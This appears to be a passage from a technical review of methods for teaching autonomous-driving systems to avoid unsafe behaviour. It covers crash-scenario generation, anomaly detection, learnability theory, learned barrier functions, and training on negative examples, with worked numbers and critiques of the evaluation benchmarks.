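Police and insurance records can also supply realistic failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) gives a language model descriptions of past crashes and prompts it to generate new ones with chosen features, such as road type. The prompt excludes crashes in which another vehicle rear-ends the ego vehicle, because the aim is to test the ego vehicle's braking.

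Feng, Yan and Liu (2023), in *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data*, tried to reproduce both how people fail at driving and how often. They trained a simulator on traffic at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and added components that adjust how often dangerous encounters end in a crash. The simulated traffic matched real traffic in crash rates, crash types and near-misses, and the researchers compared individual crashes with videos and police reports. They note that earlier simulators based on imitation produce far too many crashes. Realistic crash rates make a simulator better for estimating how safe a car is, but slower at finding the car's faults, because crashes are again rare.

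### Rare driving and dangerous driving

The remaining way to define unsafe driving as the inverse of safe driving is to train a model on normal driving and treat whatever it assigns a low probability as unsafe. This approach, called anomaly detection, requires no hostile driver or crash, and it is attractive because every developer has plenty of data on normal driving.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a million clips are unsafe. Close following occurs in 10 per cent of the safe clips and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Crossing the centre line to get round a van occurs in 0.1 per cent of the safe clips and 0.05 per cent of the unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a clip with behaviour $x$ is unsafe:

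$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\frac{0.01\,P(x\mid\text{unsafe})}{0.01\,P(x\mid\text{unsafe})+0.99\,P(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

| Behaviour | Safe clips | Unsafe clips | Chance that such a clip is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close following | 99,000 | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| Crossing the line round a van | 990 | 5 | 0.5% |

An anomaly detector would flag the line crossing, which is a hundred times rarer than close following among safe clips. But close following is about six times more likely to be unsafe.

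The detector goes wrong because it has only $P(x\mid\text{safe})$. If line crossings occurred in 5 per cent of unsafe clips instead of 0.05 per cent, a clip containing one would have a 34 per cent chance of being unsafe. The safe clips would be the same in both cases, so no amount of safe-driving data could distinguish them. Rarity ranks behaviours correctly if unsafe driving is spread evenly over everything a car could do, but real dangerous driving is concentrated in a few common habits.

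In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) tested how closely rarity corresponds to danger. They cut recordings from a 640-metre stretch of American freeway into 28,982 five-second scenes. A network predicted the second half of each scene from the first, and they based the scene's anomaly score on the largest prediction error.

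| Safety measure | Rank correlation with anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Harsh closing on another vehicle | 0.31 |
| Variation in relative speed | 0.30 |
| Smallest time-to-collision | −0.24 |
| Smallest gap | −0.16 |
| Sideways movement | 0.14 |

The first four relationships have the signs one would expect if unusual scenes were more dangerous, but they are weak. Lyu and colleagues reply that measures such as time-to-collision cover only two vehicles and miss more complicated risks. Their method flagged 388 scenes that time-to-collision and simpler statistics missed, including some in which a driver braked because another was drifting sideways. Some of these scenes may well have been dangerous, but the study includes no crashes or human judgements that would show how many.

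Other detectors look for odd combinations of measurements. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, cut 100 hours of European test drives into six-second windows and used a version of the isolation forest. This method assumes that anomalies are "few and different". It splits the data at random until each window is on its own, and an unusual window usually needs fewer splits. The score is

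$$s=2^{-h/c}$$

where $h$ is the average number of splits the window needed and $c$ is a normal number for that amount of data. With the 256 windows that the researchers gave each set of splits, $c$ is about 10.2. A window that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs four scores 0.76.

The researchers had no labels to test the detector against, so they wrote rules for what it should find. Some rules describe real hazards, such as a large change of speed on a snow-covered road. Others describe strange readings, such as severe rain on a dry road, which may be only a sensor fault. An engineer would want to know about both, but a policy trained to avoid everything the rules describe would also learn to avoid readings caused by faulty sensors.

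### What safe examples alone can teach

A classic result in learning theory helps explain why examples of safe driving alone can leave the boundary between safe and unsafe driving undetermined. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only correct examples of a language, one after another, and has to work out the whole language. He proved that no method always succeeds if the possible languages include every finite set of sentences and at least one infinite set.

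The same argument applies to driving. Suppose a learner sees only permitted following distances, in whole metres, and the true rule might be any finite list of distances or "every distance is allowed". If every distance is allowed, a successful learner must eventually settle on that answer and keep it whatever further examples it sees. By then it has seen only a finite list of distances. If that list were the true rule, the learner would never correct its answer, because only an example of a forbidden distance can contradict a rule that permits everything.

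In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out when correct examples alone are enough to learn a rule. Roughly, each candidate rule needs a finite set of "telltale" examples that no stricter candidate allows in full. "At least $c$ metres" meets this condition because a gap of exactly $c$ is a telltale example, and the learner can always guess that the minimum is the smallest gap it has seen. But the condition fails if the rule might also forbid any one larger distance, because the forbidden distance could always be one the learner hasn't seen.

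These theorems concern exactly correct rules, and a developer may accept a nearly correct one. But safe recordings can show how accurate a rule is only on the kind of driving they contain, and a hidden exception, such as a stopped school bus that a driver must not pass, can matter a great deal even if it affects few recordings. Developers who have only safe data therefore have to add an assumption, usually that driving unlike the recordings is dangerous.

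### Barrier functions learned from safe driving

A control barrier function uses a boundary of this kind to correct a car's commands. It gives each state $x$ a number $B(x)$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, and it accepts an action $u$ only if

$$\dot B(x,u)+\gamma(B(x))\ge 0$$

$\dot B$ is how fast $B$ changes under that action, and $\gamma$ limits how fast $B$ may fall. If $\gamma(B)$ is half of $B$, then $B$ can fall by at most 5 per second when it is 10, and cannot fall at all when it is zero. A filter then replaces the network's command with the nearest acceptable one.

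Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learned such a function from safe recordings alone. They needed unsafe states for training, so they made some up:

1. Train a network to estimate how likely the recorded driver was to take each action in each state.
2. Pick random actions and keep the unlikely ones.
3. Predict where each of those would lead one time step later, and label that state unsafe.

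Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated corridor with four right-angled turns, using a car whose controller always drove straight ahead. The car spent 81 per cent of the time in contact with a wall without the filter, and 1.56 per cent with it. A simpler filter that rejected unlikely actions reduced contact to 8.78 per cent at its strictest setting, and intervened 2.7 times as much. They offer no guarantee for their filter, because training enforces the conditions only at the sampled states.

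An empty corridor suits the method unusually well because the only unfamiliar thing a car can do there is approach a wall, so unfamiliar and unsafe behavior are nearly the same. On a road, however, careful drivers seldom brake at full force. If the recordings contain few emergency stops, the procedure could label the start of one as unsafe, and the filter would then resist the action most likely to prevent a crash.

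Stronger assumptions can support a guarantee. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) requires models of how the vehicle moves and what its sensors measure, with limits on the errors of both. The recorded states must also be close enough together, given how quickly the learned function $B$ can change. For example, if $B$ is 0.5 at a recorded position and can change by at most 1 per metre, it must be positive everywhere less than half a metre away. Engineers can use the paper's conditions to check whether the function is valid. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues tested the approach in the CARLA simulator using camera images.

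A learned boundary can also work in new surroundings. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), a function trained on unlabelled expert recordings classified an obstacle in a new position as unsafe, and the simulated robots avoided every collision. This is possible if the function has learned something general, such as keeping clear of obstacles. Generalizing would be much harder with a rule like the one on school buses, because the forbidden space looks like empty road.

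### Unfamiliarity as a reason for caution

An unfamiliar state may be harmless, but a network's predictions about it are less reliable. Tabbara (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, gives this reason for training a filter to avoid unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. The same reasoning justifies slowing down near an object the network doesn't recognise, even if the object turns out to be harmless.

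The drawback is that the car refuses some safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) attributes some of these refusals to the way a network compresses what it observes. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same internal code, a filter has to accept both or refuse both. A van that has broken down and a van waiting to turn left could share a code if the network discards the indicator light. A filter that stops the car from passing the turning van would then also keep it waiting behind the broken-down one. Of the three designs compared, one with a separate network for safety information mixed up the fewest states, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

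Another remedy is to base caution on the network's actual mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes an earlier filter, UNISafe, that treats a state as unsafe when several predictions of what will happen next disagree too much. The paper's own filter continually compares the predicted state with the one inferred from the latest observation. It uses recent errors to work out a range of states the car might be in, then acts on the least safe of them. The range shrinks when the predictions are accurate, so the car can drive normally through a scene that is merely unusual.

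Choosing rare clips for people to review is also sensible. In the Bayes example, someone who watched all 995 line crossings would find only five unsafe ones, far fewer than in 995 close-following clips. The other 990 would still be worth labelling, because the network can learn from them that a careful driver may go round the van.

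## Training on examples of unsafe driving

Recordings of safe driving don't show where safe driving ends and unsafe driving begins, so some researchers also train networks on recordings of unsafe driving, which they call negative examples. A developer who has clips of cars running red lights doesn't need to write a rule against running them. But a negative example shows only what to avoid, so a network can avoid copying the clip by stopping at the light or by swerving on to the pavement.

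### The last second before a crash

In *Adversarial Mixture Density Networks*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) trained a network to follow another car on a simulated motorway. Their safe data were two hours of driving by a program designed to keep a two-second headway. To get unsafe data, they trained simulated lead cars to provoke crashes and let an ordinary imitation network drive behind them. They limited the lead cars' speed and braking so that the follower could have avoided each crash. This produced more than 11,000 crashes, and they kept the last second of each.

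From the car's speed, the closing speed and the headway, the network estimates two bell curves over pedal positions, where negative values mean braking and positive values mean accelerating. One curve describes what the safe driver would do and the other what the crashing driver would do. Training fits each curve to its own data. In the states that came before crashes, it also pushes the safe curve away from the unsafe one. If both curves have width $\sigma$ and their centres are $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$, the separation that training tries to increase is

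$$D=\frac{(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The crash data doesn't need labels for the right action, but the method works only if moving away from the wrong action leads towards the right one. Suppose the crashing driver braked at −0.4 when only −1 would have prevented the crash. Pushing the safe curve away from −0.4 makes the car brake harder if the curve is centred on −0.5, but less if it is centred on −0.3. The safe recordings therefore have to put the curve on the correct side of the crashing driver's action first.

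The method also assumes that the mistake happens in the last second before impact. In the two-car scene, the follower brakes at 6 m/s² for the last 1.2 seconds, so the method would label only braking and miss the decision to drive 10 metres behind the leader.

Kuutti and colleagues tested each network in 10 hours of normal traffic and against new hostile lead cars. The last column is an average over five hostile cars, each trained against that network for up to 2,500 episodes.

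| Network | Crashes, normal traffic | Shortest headway, normal traffic (s) | Crashes, hostile cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0 | 1.74 | 800 |
| One curve, safe data only | 1 | 0.00 | 63 |
| Two curves, no push | 2 | 0.00 | 51 |
| Two curves with the push | 0 | 1.13 | 0 |

Most of the fall from 800 crashes came from replacing the plain network with one that estimates a curve, before any crash data were used. The push removed the last 51 crashes and the two in normal traffic. It also seems to have changed how the car drives. The final network mostly matched the leader's speed, while the plain imitator prioritized the two-second headway and sometimes accelerated towards a leader that was already braking. The new hostile cars had the same aim and limits as those that produced the crash data, so the result may not extend to other dangers.

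### Finding the fault in a long drive

Many recordings of unsafe driving cover a whole trip. If a driver runs a red light during a ten-minute trip, an "unsafe" label on the trip applies to all 600 seconds, though perhaps only three were dangerous. Working out which of the driver's actions made the trip unsafe is called credit assignment.

One solution is to compare the unsafe drives with a larger collection that mixes safe and unsafe drives. Keeping in lane is common in both, so it can't explain the label, but running red lights is more common in the unsafe drives. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) describes how an earlier method, SafeDICE, does this. Jang and colleagues introduced SafeDICE in 2023 for developers who have a few unsafe drives and many unlabelled ones.

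SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled drives are a mixture of safe drives and drives like the known unsafe ones. Let $\alpha$ be the unsafe share of the mixture, and let $r$ be how many times as common an action is in the unsafe drives as in the mixture. Subtracting the unsafe part and rescaling the rest shows how common the action is among safe drives, relative to the mixture:

$$w=\frac{1-\alpha r}{1-\alpha}$$

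A classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of data estimates $r$. Suppose a fifth of the mixture is unsafe. An action equally common in both sets gets a $w$ of 1, and one three times as common in the unsafe drives as in the mixture gets 0.5. At five times as common, $w$ is zero, because unsafe driving accounts for every instance of the action in the mixture.

SafeDICE uses the logarithm of $w$ as a reward for each step instead of calculating a cost directly, and a second network accounts for the steps that follow. Speeding up towards an amber light can therefore count against a driver who then runs the red. The policy learns by imitating the unlabelled drives, with less weight on the steps that look unsafe.

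### SafeMIL and bags of drives

Burnwal and colleagues use the same kinds of data in SafeMIL, but compare groups of drives, which they call bags. One bag contains only known unsafe drives, and the other contains a random selection of unlabelled ones. If a share $p$ of the unlabelled drives is safe, a bag of $K$ of them includes at least one safe drive with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If only a tenth of drives are safe, a bag of 64 has a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one safe drive.

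A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its drives. Training adjusts the costs so that unsafe bags score higher than safe ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula that other researchers apply to human preferences. Raising the cost of keeping in lane would raise both scores, so training favours raising the cost of steps that are more common in the unsafe bags. The policy then imitates the unlabelled drives, weighting each by $e^{-C/\beta}$, where $C$ is its total cost. If $\beta$ is 1, a drive with a total cost of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with a total cost of 3.

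The mathematical argument for the method assumes that all unsafe drives have similar costs. Suppose the known unsafe drives each have a cost of 10, while a bag of two unlabelled drives contains one with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 30. The unlabelled bag averages 15, so training would push the scores in the wrong direction. This could easily happen if the known unsafe drivers were mostly speeding slightly and one of the unlabelled drivers was on the wrong side of a motorway.

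The researchers tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks. In three, a robot had to move as fast as it could without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it had to get around hazards. Each task had 50 unsafe recordings and 200 unlabelled ones. The median result across tasks was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. On two of the hazard tasks, SafeMIL performed about as well as its competitors, and one competitor was safer on one task.

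### OSIL and degrees of danger

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) criticises SafeDICE for assuming that drives divide neatly into safe and unsafe, which they don't in real traffic. Suppose the known unsafe drivers all keep half-second headways, while the mixture contains headways of half a second, one second and two seconds. One-second headways never appear among the unsafe drives, so $r$ is zero for them and SafeDICE weights them as highly as two-second headways.

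OSIL needs a few clearly unsafe drives and a large mixture of otherwise successful drives, which can include any degree of danger. Its cost network compares short pieces of driving, five steps long in the main experiments. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as SafeMIL to learn to rank the cost of a piece from an unsafe drive above that of a piece from the mixture. This ranking is sometimes wrong because the mixture also contains dangerous driving, but it only needs to be right on average. OSIL never compares one-second and two-second headways directly. But if the learned cost changes smoothly with headway, the cost of a one-second headway will probably fall between those of the other two. The learned costs of whole drives closely matched the true costs on three of the six tasks and partly matched them on the others.

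The policy then minimises

$$-\log \pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,\pi(s))$$

The first term is ordinary imitation of the mixture. $Q_c$ is the expected future cost after the policy chooses its own action, and the weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones. Because $Q_c$ includes later steps, it can discourage speeding up towards an amber light even if the cost network assigns a high cost only to running the red light.

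On the same six tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. SafeDICE did little better than plain imitation on most of them, as might be expected with data that break its assumption. The comparison didn't include SafeMIL, so the factors of 2.8 and 3.7 don't show whether OSIL or SafeMIL is better. None of the tasks involved driving on a road.

OSIL also became less safe when the researchers gave it fewer unsafe examples. They warn that if important unsafe behaviours are missing from the data, the policy may not learn to avoid them. In one experiment, they added unsuccessful drives to the unsafe set, which left dangerous ones under-represented, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. For example, fifty clips of drivers running red lights would provide no direct evidence against passing a stopped school bus. If some drivers in the mixture pass stopped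 school buses, the imitation term could teach the policy to do the same.

### Choosing between paths

Driving planners can reduce the credit-assignment problem by comparing short plans for the same scene. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to choose among 8,192 typical four-second paths. The network first learns to favour paths with a high PDM score, the NAVSIM benchmark's combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. It also learns a small preference for paths near the human driver's.

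The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers often use to train language models. In each scene, the network proposes 1,024 paths. The preferred path, $a_w$, is the one that best combines a high PDM score with closeness to the human. The rejected path, $a_l$, is the one nearest to the human's among those with a PDM score below 0.3. Training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

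where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the network before this stage, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the loss is 0.69. If the network doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss would fall just as much if the preferred path became half as likely and the rejected path an eighth as likely. The network could then shift towards a third path that was neither preferred nor rejected. Shang and colleagues also keep the loss from the first stage, which should help to prevent this.

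They tried three ways of choosing the rejected path:

| Rejected path | Collisions | Road boundary | TTC | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Unsafe, nearest to the preferred path | 98.1 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Unsafe, nearest to the human's path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

Unsafe paths that look almost right were the most useful. A path that follows the human's but clips a parked lorry shows the boundary between safe and unsafe driving more precisely than one that goes into a field. However, the threshold of 0.3 excludes some dangerous plans. A plan that fails only the TTC check, with progress of 0.8 and full marks for everything else, scores 0.5, so neither of the last two rules can use it as the rejected path.

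### Correcting recorded drives

Tian and colleagues find negative examples among ordinary recordings. Their planner, SafeAlign-VLA, is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces written reasoning and a path. They label a recording negative if the time to collision (TTC) falls below 2.0 seconds at any point in the next four seconds. About 35,000 of NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples met this criterion.

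A third is a large share, given that NAVSIM already drops scenes in which the human driver fails its TTC check. Many of these drivers presumably passed that check but failed the other TTC test. The follower in the two-car scene would count as a positive example because its TTC is infinite.

Each negative recording gets a safe counterpart. To create it, a program keeps the car on the centre line of its lane, tries different patterns of acceleration and braking, and selects the result with the highest PDM score. Because the car stays on the centre line, the counterpart can show it slowing down earlier but not steering around an obstacle.

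In the first training stage, the model learns from positive recordings and then from an equal mix of positive and negative ones. For a negative recording, the prompt includes the unsafe path and an analysis of what went wrong, and the model must produce the safe path. The analysis also includes the size of the correction, so the model may partly learn to apply a given correction rather than find one.

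The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model proposes several paths, and each gets an advantage $A$, which is positive if its reward is above the average. The loss for a path $\tau$ is

$$L(\tau)=\begin{cases}A\,H(\tau,\tau_{\text{safe}}) & \text{if } A\ge 0\\ |A|\max\big(0,\ m-d(\tau,\tau_{\text{unsafe}})\big) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

Both $H$ and $d$ measure how far apart two paths are. Training moves above-average paths towards the safe counterpart. It moves below-average paths away from the unsafe recording until they are a distance $m$ from it, and no further, even if the path leaves the road on the other side. When none of the proposals is good enough, the model gets an analysis of the worst one and tries again.

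| Training | Collisions | Progress | TTC | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 98.2 | 81.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| With negative recordings and corrections | 98.8 | 80.4 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning added | 98.4 | 81.6 | 96.1 | 88.5 |
| Full method | 98.6 | 81.7 | 98.1 | 89.1 |

Tian and colleagues report an improvement of 1.3 per cent, meaning 1.3 points, over a baseline without negative data. Only part of this comes from negative data, because the full method also adds reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the corrected recordings raised the score by 0.5 points. In the second, using the safe and unsafe paths as reference points raised it by 0.4 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

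On DeepAccident, a simulated dataset with many crashes, 3.36 per cent of the model's planned paths led to a collision, compared with 5.13 per cent for the best of five general vision-language models. The model recognised about 82 per cent of the risky scenes. The tests on this dataset didn't include a version trained without negative data, so it is unknown how much the negative examples contributed to the lower collision rate.

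Tian and colleagues also describe SpanVLA, which learns from good driving, bad driving and recoveries, using data from real-world takeovers. A takeover is a useful negative example because it shows roughly when a person thought the car was going wrong and how they responded.

### Staged failures with expert answers

In SAFER, an expert labels every step of the staged crashes with the right action. Qu and colleagues' expert in CARLA is another network, so it can label millions of situations. Most of the crashes come from 13 partly trained networks, saved at different stages of learning. The researchers also disturbed the controls and scripted two mistakes, staying stopped when the car should go and braking late. They triggered late braking only when the expert could still have stopped in time afterwards.

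The first dataset contains 22 million steps, each a tenth of a second long, and 30,566 collisions. In one recording, a car travelling at 8.7 m/s accelerates towards a vehicle in its lane and hits it 1.6 seconds later. At the start of those 1.6 seconds, the expert's answer was to brake. Because every step has an expert answer, a developer doesn't have to infer the fault from a label on the whole drive.

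The system uses the recordings in two ways. One part imitates the expert's answers, including in states that only a bad driver would reach. Another predicts the consequences of possible actions, and a planner compares 135 candidate sequences at a time, with the collision estimate as a penalty. Qu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on 76 routes:

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km |
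|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert's answers | 0.647 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Planning without the collision estimate | 0.620 | 20.6 | 31.7 |
| Planning with the collision estimate | 0.702 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Further training on its own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Retraining with more pedestrian encounters | 0.801 | 5.5 | 16.0 |

The driving score combines route completion with penalties for collisions and broken rules. The collision estimate and the further training both produced statistically significant increases in the score. The final increase could be due to chance, although the improvement in the penalties alone was statistically significant.

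The last row supports the warning about missing behaviours. Only 2,896 of the 21,287 recorded collisions the researchers analysed involved a pedestrian. After they staged more cases of people stepping into the road and retrained the system, it hit about a third fewer pedestrians.

The collision estimate was much less useful for the crashes that remained. It exceeded one half during the last second in at least 95 per cent of recorded crashes from the training data. The final system had 68 collisions while moving, and the estimate for its own plan reached one half before only about 5 per cent of them. Some of this is expected, because the planner avoids the crashes it can predict.

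### What the correction adds

In two of the experiments, unsafe examples improved driving without matching corrections. Kuutti and colleagues eliminated the last 51 crashes by training the policy to differ from the crashing driver's actions. In SAFER, the collision estimate learns from recorded outcomes, without the expert's answers, and it raised the driving score from 0.620 to 0.702. Both systems also imitated safe driving, so the unsafe examples only had to refine a policy that could already drive.

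DriveDPO always pairs the unsafe path with a better one, but the choice of unsafe path mattered by itself. Changing only the rule for choosing the rejected path raised the score from 89.3 to 90.0.

The evidence for SafeAlign-VLA is harder to interpret because its first stage replaces a third of the human paths with paths that have better PDM scores. This could explain the whole 0.5-point gain, even if the model learned nothing from the unsafe paths. Separating the two effects would require one version trained to imitate the corrected paths without the unsafe ones, and another trained on the unsafe paths without corrections.

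Qu and colleagues never trained SAFER without the expert's answers, but their results for DreamerV3, a general reinforcement learning method, allow a partial comparison. They trained DreamerV3 on all the same recordings without those answers, though it still had a reward for every step and used a part of the expert network that processes observations. It scored 0.82 to SAFER's 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance, and hit fewer pedestrians (1.1 per 100 kilometres, compared with 5.5). The expert's answers may therefore add little when a learner already has consequences and rewards to learn from.

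The choice of learning method also matters. Three other methods trained on the same recordings without the answers scored between 0.43 and 0.73. In a second simulator, with hostile traffic, DreamerV3 crashed in 44 per cent of drives and SAFER in 31 per cent. SAFER had also practised in that simulator, while DreamerV3 had not, so the answers may not explain the whole difference.

### One score for labels and tests

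DriveDPO uses the PDM score to choose the preferred and rejected paths, and its main test reports the same score. SafeAlign-VLA uses the score to choose the corrected paths, includes it in the reward, and uses it in the test. The gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points show that the networks learned to drive in ways that raise the score, but they are much weaker evidence that the cars became safer.

When Shang and colleagues trained a network on the PDM score alone, it scored 87.2, compared with 82.5 for a network that only imitated people. But it did worse at avoiding collisions, scoring 95.3 on that term compared with the imitator's 97.6. It stayed on the road more often and made more progress, which raised its overall score by more than the extra collisions lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed composite score can't capture every risk.

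DriveDPO also had a driving score of 62.0 in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, ahead of the four other methods compared. This is more independent evidence about the planner as a whole, but the comparison didn't include a version without preference training.

The SafeMIL and OSIL experiments have a similar overlap. Burnwal and colleagues hid each task's true cost from the learner but used it both to select the unsafe drives and to grade the policy. This fairly tests whether a method can recover a known cost from labels on whole drives, but not what happens when people choose the unsafe drives and overlook a kind of danger.

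When a planner is trained and tested with the same score, an omission in that score affects both. NAVSIM's original PDM score has no term for red lights. A plan that runs a red light without coming close to anyone can therefore become the preferred path in a training pair, and a network that learns to drive that way loses no points for it in testing.
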